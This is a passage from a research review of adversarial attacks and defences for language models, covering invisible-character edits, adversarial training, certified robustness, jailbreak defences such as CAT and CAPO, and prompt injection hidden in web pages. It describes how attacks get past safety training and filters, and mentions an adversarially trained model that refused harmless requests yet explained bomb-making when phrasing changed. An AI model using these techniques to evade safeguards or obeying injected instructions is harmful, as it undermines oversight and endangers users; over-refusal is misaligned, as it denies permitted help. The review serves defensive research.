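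The model receives the stored characters, and a character outside its vocabulary turns a familiar word into an "unknown" token or splits it into the wrong pieces. *Fact-Saboteurs* uses this to hide evidence from a fact-checking system. It chooses which characters to change with a search that needs only the model's scores, and the search often picks characters in names and main verbs.

Whether a character is invisible depends on the software that displays it. *Data Provenance Auditing of Fine-Tuned Large Language Models with a Text-Preserving Technique* (2025) tested 235 control and formatting characters in a terminal, a text document and a spreadsheet file, and found 130 that had no visible effect in any of them. Even those may show up in some browsers or editors. Some of these tricks seem to work reliably on phones. For *Johnny Still Receives Spam SMS* (2026), researchers sent text messages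 with invisible and look-alike characters, which arrived intact and looked the same on Android phones and iPhones.

Criminals were using invisible characters by the end of 2018. *Fall of Giants* (2021) describes a phishing campaign, discovered by the security company Avanan, that put zero-width characters inside malicious web addresses to get them past Microsoft's filters. This is close to the case that Gilmer and colleagues had failed to find a few months earlier, but not quite the same, because the criminals had written the emails themselves. Recipients had no original to compare them with, so the links only needed to look normal.

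The claim that edits to text are always visible therefore holds only for edits that change the words on the screen. An attacker can also change the underlying characters while the text looks the same. When the two versions look identical, a reader cannot find a difference in meaning, grammar or naturalness, so the attack meets Morris and colleagues' constraints on all three without a synonym list or a similarity score.

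These edits still differ from altered photographs, where the person and the network receive the same pixels but respond differently. In text, the display hides part of the input from the person, much as the ultrasonic commands to voice assistants used sounds that only the microphone picked up. A defender can therefore remove many of these edits before the text reaches the model, without making the model itself more robust. The Unicode Consortium publishes lists of look-alike characters that could help. However, deleting every unusual character would damage ordinary writing, because some languages run from right to left and some need invisible characters to control how letters join.

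## Defences carried over from images to text

Miyato, Dai and Goodfellow brought adversarial training to text in *Adversarial Training Methods for Semi-Supervised Text Classification* (May 2016), a month after Papernot and colleagues' attack on film reviews. They perturbed the embeddings directly, without turning the result back into words.

Let *s* be the embeddings of a whole text joined into one list, and *p*(*y* | *s*) the probability the classifier gives to the right label *y*. The perturbation is

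*r* = −*ε* · *g* / |*g*|, where *g* = ∇ₛ log *p*(*y* | *s*).

Moving against the gradient *g* lowers the probability of the right label fastest. Dividing *g* by its L2 length |*g*| and multiplying by *ε* gives a step of length *ε*. If the gradient is (0.3, −0.4), its length is 0.5, and an *ε* of 0.1 gives a perturbation *r* of (−0.06, 0.08). Training adds the loss at the perturbed input *s* + *r* to the ordinary loss. A classifier could make perturbations of any fixed size *ε* harmless by learning very large embeddings, so the researchers rescaled the embeddings to a standard size.

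Miyato, Dai and Goodfellow trained text classifiers on adversarially perturbed word embeddings to improve accuracy on ordinary text. They did not present this as a defence, because an attacker who can only submit text cannot produce such embeddings. A variant, virtual adversarial training, uses the perturbation that most changes the classifier's output. Finding that perturbation does not require the correct label, so the classifier can also learn from unlabelled text, such as reviews.

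| Training | Error on ordinary IMDB reviews |
|---|---|
| Ordinary | 7.39% |
| Random noise, labelled reviews | 7.20% |
| Random noise, labelled and unlabelled reviews | 6.78% |
| Adversarial | 6.21% |
| Virtual adversarial | 5.91% |

The training also separated words that fit the same sentences but mean opposite things. Adversarial training moved "bad" from third-nearest neighbour of "good" to 19th. However, virtual adversarial training raised the error on a small set of one-sentence reviews from 17.9% to 19.1%.

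### Better accuracy, little protection

*FreeLB* (Zhu, Cheng and colleagues, 2019) reduced the computation needed for this kind of training in transformers. Projected gradient descent with *K* steps normally needs *K* extra passes through the network before each update of the parameters. But each pass that computes the gradient for the embeddings also yields the gradient for the parameters with almost no extra computation. *FreeLB* averaged these parameter gradients over the *K* steps and made one update. BERT's score on GLUE, a collection of language tasks, rose from 78.3 to 79.4, and the score of the stronger RoBERTa rose from 88.5 to 88.8.

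On images, by contrast, adversarial training had lowered ordinary accuracy, by as much as 15% on ImageNet according to Zhu and colleagues. One likely reason for the difference is that the perturbations in text were too small to reach another word. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) reports that in BERT-tiny, a very small version of BERT with a vocabulary of 30,522 tokens, the median token is 0.106 from its nearest neighbour in the L-infinity norm. In *Repurposing Adversarial Perturbations for Continual Learning* (2026), perturbations substantially changed the embeddings, but the nearest real token stayed the same. Training of this kind smooths the classifier around each word, which helps against overfitting, but it may never expose the classifier to a perturbation that reaches another word.

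Zhu and colleagues call an attacker who perturbs embeddings strictly stronger than one who edits text, because text edits can't produce most of these perturbations. But if the perturbations must be small, they exclude the word swaps that a real attacker can make. Zhu and colleagues measured robustness only in embedding space.

*Searching for an Effective Defender* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2021) tested such training against real word swaps. The table gives BERT's accuracy on AG News.

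| Training | Unaltered news | Under TextFooler | Under BERT-Attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.5% | 19.1% | 27.2% |
| Projected gradient descent on embeddings | 94.7% | 24.8% | 39.4% |
| Altered texts added to the training data | 94.4% | 38.6% | 42.9% |

Training on perturbed embeddings did not reduce accuracy but gave only 5.7 points of protection against TextFooler. Adding altered texts to the training data gave 19.5 points, although this method had not helped Alzantot and colleagues against their genetic attack. Ebrahimi and colleagues also found that training on real letter swaps protected against HotFlip better than adding noise to the embeddings did.

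Li and colleagues then ran FreeLB with more steps and larger perturbations of the embeddings. This version beat the best earlier defence by 13.6 points under TextFooler and raised accuracy on unaltered news by 0.6 points, which fits the explanation that the original perturbations were too small. However, the tests capped queries per text, so an attacker allowed more queries might do better. FreeLB is still used as a baseline, for example in *Hybrid Adversarial Defence for Natural Language Understanding Tasks* (2026).

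### Continuous adversarial training of chat models

Companies train chat models to refuse harmful requests, and attackers look for prompts that get an answer anyway. One attack, GCG, adds a string of tokens to the request and improves the string by trying many replacements. An earlier defence, R2D2, trained a model on such strings, each of which took about 2,570 passes through the model. In *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks*, Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues (2024) perturbed the request's embeddings instead, which took 20 passes. Their full training needed at least 299 times less computation than R2D2's.

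Let *x* be a harmful request, *y* a refusal and *ŷ* the start of a harmful answer. The attack looks for the perturbation *δ* that makes *ŷ* most probable, moving each token's embedding by at most 5% to 10% of the average embedding's length. The first of their two methods, CAT, then minimises

−log *p*(*y* | *x* + *δ*) + log *p*(*ŷ* | *x* + *δ*) + the ordinary loss on harmless conversations.

The last term keeps the model from learning to refuse everything. The second method, CAPO, does not need harmless conversations because its loss discourages the model from moving far from its original behaviour.

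Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues (2026), in *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs*, point out that the goal for a chat model differs from the goal for a classifier. A chat model should avoid harmful output whatever the prompt, so nobody has to show that an altered prompt keeps its original meaning. Nor does anyone have to decide whether a perturbed embedding keeps its meaning, a question with no clear answer.

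Training on embeddings protected these models against attacks made of real text. PAIR, an attack in which another language model rewrites the request, succeeded 40% of the time against a Zephyr model trained with R2D2 and 10% of the time against one trained with CAT. After CAPO, the small model Phi-3-mini resisted all the GCG, AutoDAN and PAIR attacks in the main test, but the test had only 40 requests, so the true success rate could still be as high as about 7%. Fine-tuning another model, Gemma, with CAPO but without the perturbations gave no protection, so the protection depended on the perturbations. *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory* (2026) proposes an explanation for why protection carries over from embeddings to text, based on a simplified linear transformer.

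Xhonneux and colleagues also found that adversarial training can teach a model to react to phrasing. The R2D2 model refused "Tell me a story", which has the form of the harmful requests in its training data, but explained how to build a bomb when the request began with "Could you please". Their own models were sensitive to phrasing too, though they refused far fewer harmless requests. The researchers tested no model with more than 7 billion parameters.

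Later work put real text back into training. *MixAT* (2025) combines perturbed embeddings with token attacks and reports that training on either kind alone generalises less well. Hu and colleagues observe that adversarially trained models still comply when someone translates a harmful request or puts it in the past tense. They attribute this to training data that cover too few ways of asking, because training only protects against prompts close to those in the data. They use a diffusion language model, which can fill in a prompt to fit a given answer, to write 1,000 prompts for each harmful answer. They then keep the 16 that work best and train on perturbed versions of their embeddings. They report considerably better robustness than with CAT.

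Perturbing embeddings does not always help. *SecPO* (2026) deals with prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that a model is only supposed to process. On Llama 3.1 8B, attacks succeeded 2.2% to 7.0% of the time after six versions of training with perturbed embeddings, compared with 1.8% after training on a fixed set of written attacks.

### Proving that no listed substitution works

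A network that does well in tests after adversarial training may still fail against a better attack. For images, interval bound propagation (IBP) can rule this out. If each pixel may change by at most *ε*, its value lies in a known interval. From these intervals, a program calculates, layer by layer, an interval that must contain each value in the network. If the right label's lowest possible score is above every other label's highest possible score, no permitted change can make the network misclassify the image.

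Two papers published in September 2019 adapted interval bound propagation to text: *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions* (Jia, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2019) and *Achieving Verified Robustness to Symbol Substitutions via Interval Bound Propagation* (Huang, Stanforth and colleagues, 2019). Jia and colleagues let the attacker replace every word with any word on its list of synonyms, which gives the median IMDB review 10³¹ possible versions, too many to check individually. They instead calculate with the smallest box that contains the embeddings of a word and all its synonyms.

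This example uses an invented word with three synonyms, two-number embeddings, and a single linear layer, *z* = 2*x*₁ − 3*x*₂ + 0.5. The classifier labels a review negative if *z* is above zero.

| Word | *x*₁ | *x*₂ | *z* |
|---|---|---|---|
| terrible | 0.8 | 0.1 | 1.8 |
| awful | 0.7 | 0.3 | 1.0 |
| horrible | 0.9 | 0.4 | 1.1 |
| dreadful | 0.6 | 0.2 | 1.1 |

The box runs from 0.6 to 0.9 in *x*₁ and from 0.1 to 0.4 in *x*₂. To get the lowest possible *z*, the program takes the low end where the weight is positive and the high end where it is negative:

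lowest *z* = 2 · 0.6 − 3 · 0.4 + 0.5 = 0.5

highest *z* = 2 · 0.9 − 3 · 0.1 + 0.5 = 2.0

The lower bound of 0.5 is above zero, so no synonym can change the label. The four words actually score between 1.0 and 1.8, and the computed bound is wider because it includes the corner (0.6, 0.4), where there is no word. If the layer added −0.2 instead of 0.5, the lower bound would be −0.2 and the proof would fail, even though all four words would still score at least 0.3. Images do not have this problem at the input, because the attacker may change a pixel to any value in its box.

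Huang and colleagues limit the attacker to *δ* substitutions, but boxes around every word would allow all the words to change at once. They instead take each version of the text with one substitution, multiply its difference from the original by *δ*, pass the result through the first layer, and record the lowest and highest outputs. In the example, with one substitution allowed, this gives exactly 1.0 to 1.8. From the second layer on, they use ordinary intervals.

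The bounds widen from layer to layer, so they prove almost nothing about a normally trained network. Both teams therefore added the worst-case loss calculated from the bounds to the training loss. Jia and colleagues also trained a layer that moves the embeddings so that synonyms fit into smaller boxes. The table gives results for their convolutional network on IMDB. Certified accuracy is the share of reviews that the network provably labels correctly in every permitted version.

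| Training | Accuracy under the genetic attack | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 7.9% | 0.1% |
| Random substitutions added to the data | 35.2% | 0.3% |
| Interval bounds | 75.0% | 74.2% |

Under the worst possible substitutions, the last network's accuracy must lie between 74.2% and 75.0%. The defence lowered ordinary accuracy from 89% to 81%. For natural language inference, a simple model's ordinary accuracy fell from 83% to 79%, and its certified accuracy was 72.7%.

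Giving all synonyms the same embedding would be a simpler way to guarantee robustness to synonym swaps, but Jia and colleagues found that chains of synonyms would leave 19,122 of their 50,000 words sharing one embedding, including "good", "bad", "excellent" and "terrible".

Text has one advantage over images here, because a computer can try every permitted edit when only a few are allowed at once. Huang and colleagues did this for short film reviews, allowing up to three keyboard errors, which meant as many as 1,436,026 versions of one sentence.

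| Training | Unaltered text | Under HotFlip | Every version tried |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 79.8% | 36.5% | 10.3% |
| Adversarial, using HotFlip | 79.0% | 74.9% | 25.8% |
| Interval bounds | 74.2% | 73.1% | 73.1% |

When tested with HotFlip, the adversarially trained network appeared almost three times as robust as it was. Substituting synonyms produced far fewer altered versions of a text than introducing typing errors, so there were far fewer to miss. With synonyms, adversarial training gave 85.0% accuracy on unaltered text and 74.6% under the exhaustive check, compared with 81.7% and 76.5% for training with interval bounds.

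These networks had only a few layers, and Huang and colleagues expected the bounds to become looser in deeper ones. Researchers have certified transformers against small changes to the embeddings, but such a certificate may not cover replacing even one word with another. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* uses a radius of 0.001 for BERT-tiny, and the closest two tokens are 30 times that distance apart.

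### Voting over random synonyms

Randomised smoothing needs only the network's outputs, not its internal details. It classifies an image by adding random noise to it many times and returning the label the network gives most often. A small adversarial change hardly alters the distribution of noisy images, so it can change how often the network gives each label only slightly. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019) reports a provable accuracy of 49% on ImageNet for any change with an L2 norm below 127/255.

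Ye, Gong and Liu (2020), in *SAFER*, replaced the noise with synonyms. Their method swaps each word at random for one of up to 100 related words, or keeps it, and counts the classifier's votes over 5,000 such versions. If the attacker replaces a word with a listed synonym, the random draws come from a different set of related words, but the two sets overlap. Let *q*ᵢ be the smallest overlap for word *i* with any of its synonyms, as a share of the set. The attacker can then change any label's share of the vote by at most

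*Q* = 1 − *q*₁ · *q*₂ · … · *q*ₙ.

The right label's share of the vote could fall by *Q* and its closest rival's could rise by *Q*, so the text is safe if the right label leads by more than 2*Q*. If only two words have synonyms, with overlaps of 0.95 and 0.9, *Q* is 1 − 0.95 × 0.9 = 0.145, and the right label needs a lead of 0.29. With 5,000 samples and two labels, it needs another 0.046 to keep the risk of a false certificate below 1%. A vote of 80% to 20% is enough, since it gives a lead of 0.6. If three words each had an overlap of 0.8, *Q* would be 0.488, and even a vote of 98% to 2% would fail.

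A larger set of related words increases the overlap but blurs the text more. The table gives results for a convolutional network on IMDB.

| Largest number of related words | Accuracy on unaltered reviews | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 88.47% | 65.58% |
| 100 | 88.09% | 81.16% |
| 1,000 | 67.54% | 65.13% |

With the same synonym lists, Ye and colleagues measured a certified accuracy of 79.74% for Jia and colleagues' method and 78.74% for Huang and colleagues'. The larger gain was that smoothing works with any classifier. With BERT, it certified 87.35% of IMDB reviews, while TextFooler cut an undefended BERT's accuracy to 20.1%. The results on Amazon reviews with five possible labels were much weaker, at 24.92%. A classifier that always gave the most common label would be certified on at least 20%, because that label must cover at least a fifth of the reviews.

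An image certificate covers every change within its radius, including unforeseen ones, whereas a synonym certificate covers only combinations of listed words. It doesn't cover misspellings, added sentences or synonyms missing from the list. Li and colleagues found that all but one of the certified defences they reviewed assumed that the defender knows the attacker's list, an assumption they call unrealistic. The list can also include words that aren't synonyms. Counter-fitted embeddings, for example, place "British" and "BBC" close together. If the list contains that pair, the certificate requires the same label even where the swap changes the meaning.

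The exception, RanMASK, needs no list because it hides words at random instead of replacing them. If an attacker has changed five words in a 44-word news item, hiding 90% of the words leaves about four visible, and 61% of the masked copies contain none of the changed words. Hiding 40% reduces that share to less than 1%. According to *MaskPure* (2024), hiding 90% gave an accuracy of 91.1% on AG News and a guarantee against any five changed words for the median text, while hiding 40% gave 96.2% and a guarantee against one. *RobustMask* (2025) applies random masking to search rankings, and *CluCERT* (2025) combines it with similar-word replacement for large language models.

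A guarantee that a classifier's prediction will stay the same when any five words are changed also covers changes that reverse the correct label. This may seldom matter for news topics, but a film-review classifier certified against changing "wouldn't rent" to "would rent" would be overstable, meaning that its prediction would stay the same even though the correct label had changed.

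## Large language models, 2023 to 2026

A film-review classifier only assigns one of two labels, while a chat model accepts any text, takes its task from the prompt and can write anything in reply. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that the shift to chat models removed much of what had made attacks on image classifiers easy to define.

Attacks on images need a limit on how much the image changes, because replacing a photograph of a cat with one of a dog also changes the classifier's answer without exposing a fault. Developers of chat models often want the model never to write a certain kind of text, whatever the prompt, so the attacker may write anything and has no original to stay close to. There is also no single right reply to compare with, and people can disagree about whether a reply is harmful.

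More of the approach from image research still applies when a question has a known answer, as in arithmetic or multiple choice. Researchers can still look for the change that does the most damage and check whether it also causes errors in other models. Attackers who have the model's parameters can still use input gradients, through token searches based on HotFlip. Researchers still have to test a defence against attacks designed to defeat it, but such attacks have become harder to build.

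### Benchmarks built from older attacks

*Adversarial GLUE* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2021), usually called AdvGLUE, collected examples from 14 attacks, including TextFooler and BERT-Attack, on five of the GLUE language tasks. Wang and colleagues generated the automatic examples by attacking BERT and RoBERTa models, and kept only those that also fooled the models they had not been made for. They also dropped examples from word-level attacks if more than 15% of the words had changed. Five online workers labelled each remaining example, and the team kept it only if at least four chose the original label.

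About 90% of the examples failed these checks. The automatic checks removed 60% to 80% of the examples before any worker saw them, so workers could have rejected at most 40% of the total. This breakdown, from Wang and colleagues, does not support their summary, which attributes the failures to changed meanings and misled readers.

BERT's average score fell from 85.8 on the ordinary tasks to 33.7 on AdvGLUE, ELECTRA's from 93.2 to 41.7, and DeBERTa's from 92.7 to 60.9. Most of the examples were selected because they had already fooled several models, so these scores don't measure how often an attack succeeds on an ordinary text. Training with FreeLB, which perturbs embeddings, raised RoBERTa's score only from 50.2 to 50.5.

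Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *PromptRobust*, moved the edits from the text to the instruction. An instruction such as "Classify this review as positive or negative" can serve for thousands of reviews, so one bad edit can spoil the answers to all of them. For an instruction *P*, they look for the permitted change *δ* that solves

maximise over *δ* the sum over texts *x* of loss(answer to *P* + *δ* followed by *x*, right answer for *x*).

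An altered instruction works like a universal trigger. Seven older black-box attacks produced 4,788 altered prompts for 13 datasets. The word-replacement attacks, TextFooler and BERT-Attack, reduced the models' performance by an average of 31% and 33%. Typing errors reduced it by 17% to 21%, and irrelevant text added at the end reduced it by 11% to 12%.

When attacked, the open model Vicuna lost 69% of its performance, Llama 2 lost 51%, ChatGPT 18% and GPT-4 8%. GPT-4's figure is not comparable with the others because the researchers reused prompts made against ChatGPT, and transferred attacks are usually weaker. Attacking GPT-4 directly would have cost too much.

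At least 85% of the people surveyed found the altered prompts acceptable. But a poor synonym does more harm in an instruction than in a review, because the instruction determines the right answer. If an attack changes "Is this review positive?" to "Is this review definite?", a model that changes its answer may simply be following the new instruction.

### Typing errors and paraphrases in newer models

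Many later tests use random edits instead of searching for harmful ones. In *Brittlebench*, Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) altered the questions in six multiple-choice benchmarks. They tested models including Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and OpenAI's GPT-5, which they ran with minimal reasoning. The table gives the percentage points lost under the most damaging edit of each kind, averaged over the benchmarks.

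| Kind of edit | Claude Opus 4.5 | GPT-5 | Qwen 32B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typing errors, wrong spacing, missing common words | 6.5 | 9.3 | 7.5 | 9.4 |
| Spaces, quotation marks or line breaks around the prompt | 1.9 | 0.8 | 5.4 | 21.6 |
| Added material, such as a persona or an emotional phrase | 1.6 | 4.8 | 0.8 | 14.8 |
| Paraphrases | 0.4 | 5.7 | 0.5 | 0.0 |

The edits rarely changed the right answer. In 99.8% of the cases checked, the question kept all the information needed to answer it. A language model did most of the checking, and three experts did some of it. GPT-4o wrote the paraphrases, and Romanou and colleagues suspect that its standardised wording made some questions easier.

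These losses are much smaller than those TextFooler caused in BERT, but they understate what an attacker could do. The "most damaging" edit is the one that lowers accuracy the most across a whole benchmark, whereas an attacker could choose a different edit for each question. Edits can also compound, and two in a row lowered the accuracy of Qwen3 8B on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, by up to about 45%.

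Larger models are not always more robust. *Evaluating Robustness of Large Language Models Against Multilingual Typographical Errors* (2025) tested 18 open models on typing errors typical of different languages' keyboards, and both small and large models lost accuracy. In *RoParQ* (2025), larger models usually answered paraphrased questions more consistently, but not perfectly.

Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found in *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning* that the kind of edit affected accuracy more than the length it added. They altered one character in 10% of the words. On GSM8K, a set of arithmetic word problems, swapping neighbouring letters cut the accuracy of Qwen3.5 9B from 84.5% to 56.9%, and replacing a letter with one from a neighbouring key cut it to 70.6%. Adding fillers such as "um" left it at 84.0%. They also tested GPT-5.4 with reasoning off and on.

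| GPT-5.4 | No errors | Wrong key | Swapped letters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four benchmarks, reasoning off | 90.8% | 81.5% | 85.8% |
| Four benchmarks, reasoning on | 90.5% | 75.8% | 81.8% |
| GSM8K only, reasoning off | 97% | 93% | 82% |
| GSM8K only, reasoning on | 96% | 87% | 73% |

GPT-5.4 lost more accuracy with reasoning on. Each benchmark had only 100 questions, so the differences on GSM8K alone could be chance, but the averages across benchmarks differ in the same direction.

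Some of the GSM8K errors may have occurred because the edits changed the correct answer. In the four open models, 77% of previously right answers became wrong when a letter-swap edit changed a number, compared with 33% when it did not. If "48 apples" becomes "84 apples", a careful person will also get a different answer, so the altered problem is not an adversarial example. Damaged numbers can't explain every loss, though, because GPT-5.4 with reasoning on also lost 23 points to keyboard errors on HellaSwag, where the task is to choose how a passage continues.

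Spelling correction is still an unreliable fix, as it was for translation in 2017. For Llama 3.1 8B, it recovered 30% of the accuracy lost to keyboard errors on one reading benchmark and 13% on GSM8K. When the errors were swapped letters, it lowered accuracy further on both benchmarks because it often chose a real but wrong word.

### Distracting text

In *Lost in the Noise*, Lee, Jo and colleagues (2026) revived Jia and Liang's idea of adding misleading text to a question. They added a random document, an unrelated chat history, or a distractor that a language model wrote for that question. The table gives results for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro on three of their eleven datasets.

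| Task | Nothing added | Random document | Unrelated chat | Purpose-written distractor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions that need several documents (MultihopRAG) | 84.0 | 81.0 | 82.8 | 33.0 |
| Competition mathematics (AIME 2025) | 87.7 | 81.3 | 83.3 | 83.2 |
| Customer service with software tools (retail) | 74.8 | 70.4 | 40.0 | 25.2 |

The purpose-written distractors reduced performance on mathematics only a little, perhaps because a problem states everything needed to solve it, while a model answering from documents has to decide which of them to believe. Lee and colleagues removed distractors that helped with the answer. Jia and Liang instead tested whether people could still answer correctly.

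Their headline figure, a fall of up to 80%, depends heavily on their use of the harmonic mean, which one very low score can drag down. The model with the 80% fall, a small version of DeepSeek-R1, dropped from 10.2 to 0.8 on the retail task. The ordinary average of its eleven scores still fell by 45%, from 48.5 to 26.8.

Training can help models handle distractors. Lee and colleagues rewarded a small model, Qwen3 4B, for picking out the useful information as well as for answering correctly. Its harmonic mean with purpose-written distractors rose from 24.6 to 33.4. Rewarding only correct answers raised it to 31.5.

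Irrelevant text does less harm when a model can tell it is irrelevant. In *The Logic Chain Breaking Point* (2026), models had to draw a conclusion from a few logical rules mixed with irrelevant ones. Most stayed accurate with 32 irrelevant rules, and some made no mistakes with 128. However, a 14-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 fell to 65% accuracy with 64 irrelevant rules.

### Reasoning time as a defence

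In *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) tested whether models are harder to fool when they reason for longer. They gave sums and harder mathematics problems to two early reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini. Each prompt contained a marked passage that the model was told to ignore, and the attacker could write anything in that passage. The attacker tried to make the model give one of three wrong answers: 42, the right answer plus one, or the right answer times seven. A program can check for each of these, so nobody has to judge whether the attack succeeded.

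In one attack, the passage contained many worked examples with the wrong kind of answer. Longer passages fooled the models more often, but at any given length the attack's success rate fell towards zero as the models reasoned for longer. When the attacker's goal was to make the model multiply by seven, the success rate first rose with more reasoning. The researchers think a model with very little reasoning time could not follow the attacker's pattern.

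OpenAI researchers inserted instructions to output a fixed word into web pages that contained the answer to a question. In most settings, the models ignored these instructions every time if they reasoned for long enough, even though OpenAI had not trained them against the attacks. Unlike adversarial training on images, which usually lowers accuracy on ordinary inputs, longer reasoning tends to raise it.

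Other studies found limits to this defence. *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?* (Wu, Xiang and colleagues, 2025) confirmed the benefit in smaller open models but found that it reversed when the intermediate reasoning was exposed. According to *Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025), extra reasoning helps most when a model is already fairly robust. *Consistency of Large Reasoning Models Under Multi-Turn Attacks* (Li, Krishnan and Padman, 2026) tested nine reasoning models over several rounds of conversation. Most resisted pressure to change their answers better than ordinary models did, but misleading suggestions worked on all of them. Romanou and colleagues found that Claude Opus 4.5 still lost an average of 2.38 points to word-level edits with step-by-step reasoning, compared with 2.79 without it.

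Differences between the tasks may explain some of the apparent contradiction in the results for typing errors and distractors. Zaremba and colleagues specified in their prompts which passage to ignore, so a model could recover by checking its instructions. Reasoning can't restore a number that a typing error has replaced, and a model can mistake a false document for evidence and reason from it. Lee and colleagues found that when distractors were present, accuracy fell as models reasoned for longer.

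Attackers can still get round the safety training of leading models, and longer reasoning has given mixed results against such attacks.

### Images and sound bring back continuous inputs

Text is harder to attack because an attacker must choose whole tokens, but models that accept images or sound lack this protection. Typically, an encoder turns an image into a list of vectors, which the language model processes alongside the word embeddings. The vectors change smoothly with the pixels, so an attacker who has the parameters can compute a gradient back to the image and change each pixel by one or two levels. Szegedy and colleagues described this problem in 2013.

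Zaremba and colleagues measured how much continuous inputs help an attacker. In their mathematics tests, they filled the marked passage with arbitrary embedding vectors instead of text. They tuned the vectors by gradient descent on one set of problems and tested them on another. With no limit on the vectors' length, a few were enough to fool the model nearly every time, but they had grown to more than 1,000 times the length of ordinary embeddings. When the vectors were limited to the average length of a real token's embedding, longer reasoning gave more protection, though attacks with enough vectors still often succeeded. Users can't submit such vectors by typing into a chat window, but they can indirectly control similar ones by uploading a picture, within the limits of what the encoder can produce.

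They also used photographs that other researchers had altered to fool Google's Bard, changing each pixel value by at most 16/255. The same alterations had also fooled GPT-4V, an OpenAI model that accepts images, 45% of the time. When a version of o1 that accepts images reasoned for longer, it classified both the altered photographs and the originals more accurately. This shows some resistance to alterations made against other models, but an attack designed for o1 could succeed more often.

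A model can reason about a picture and still misread it. *Assessing Adversarial Robustness of Latent Reasoning Models* (2026) describes a nearly invisible change that made a model answer wrongly even though it zoomed in on and highlighted parts of the image while reasoning. Visible distractions can also mislead models. In *Are Reasoning Vision-Language Models Robust to Semantic Visual Distractions?* (2026), reasoning models generally mentioned irrelevant objects more often than the models they were built from, especially in wrong answers.

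The problem of adversarial images is still unsolved. Zaremba and colleagues cite an ImageNet classifier with about a billion parameters, adversarially trained on about 5 billion examples. It classifies 71% of images correctly under AutoAttack when each pixel value may change by up to 4/255. Sound, like images, is a continuous input, which is why muting clips work on language models that accept speech.

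### Is the research making progress?

Rando and colleagues point out that researchers have failed for a decade to solve even the "toy" problem of small pixel changes. They expect less progress on language models, because the problems there are harder to define, solve and evaluate.

Mądry and colleagues could train a robust image network because a program could find nearly the worst change to an image within a fixed limit. No formula measures the harm in a chat model's output, so an automatic attack has to optimise a substitute measure. Searching over tokens is also so inefficient that Rando and colleagues compare it to random search, and they report that human experts often find stronger attacks. Developers therefore train against known attacks and cannot tell how close the model is to withstanding the worst one.

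To evaluate attacks and defences, researchers usually use another language model to judge whether a reply is harmful, but that judge makes mistakes and can itself be fooled. A defence that filters replies in much the same way as the judge may get a nearly perfect score without stopping the attacks that the judge misses. A model that refuses everything is safe but useless, so researchers also have to measure how helpful a model remains with the defence in place. Companies often update their models without notice, which prevents others from repeating a test on the same version.

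Rando and colleagues recommend narrow, well-defined problems for work meant to advance scientific understanding. Attacks on text classifiers seem to qualify, and researchers still publish new ones. *Vulnerability of Natural Language Classifiers to Evolutionary Generated Adversarial Text* (Singh, Brownlee and Elawady, June 2026) describes a genetic attack that hides a randomly chosen word and uses up to four words on each side to find replacements. The attack keeps the replacement that moves the classifier furthest towards the wrong label, then combines successful edits from different copies of the text, much as Alzantot and colleagues had done. The table compares it with two older attacks on BERT.

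| Attack | Accuracy, film reviews | Words changed | Accuracy, AG News | Words changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84.2% | – | 95.1% | – |
| A2T | 59.8% | 12.0% | 82.9% | 7.7% |
| BAE | 36.5% | 13.7% | 81.6% | 7.3% |
| Genetic attack | 19.5% | 20.7% | 73.2% | 12.3% |

The new attack does not require replacements to have a similar meaning or the same part of speech, so its lead may come partly from accepting worse replacements. Yoo and colleagues had warned about this kind of comparison in 2020. The attack sometimes changed "the" to "per", and it replaced "Melbourne" with other Australian cities. A clear definition of success is of limited use when the altered texts may no longer mean the same thing as the originals. The newest target, BERT, dates from 2018, so the results are weak evidence about current language models.

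Rando and colleagues also give the case against their own view. Researchers studied small pixel changes because they made a manageable test, although real attackers are not limited to them, as Gilmer and colleagues had stressed in 2018. On this view, the problems look harder because researchers are now working on the real ones, and newer models are harder to attack than older ones. Rando and colleagues reply that newer models may have improved against typical attacks, but an attacker needs only one prompt that works. They add that nobody can tell how much progress there has been without reliable evaluation.

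OpenAI's mathematics and web-page tests address part of this complaint. The attacker can write anything in one part of the input, yet success is easy to check, so a realistic attacker does not always make a problem vague. The tests do less to address the concern about evaluation, because OpenAI tested its own models, and Zaremba and colleagues acknowledge that stronger attacks than theirs may exist.
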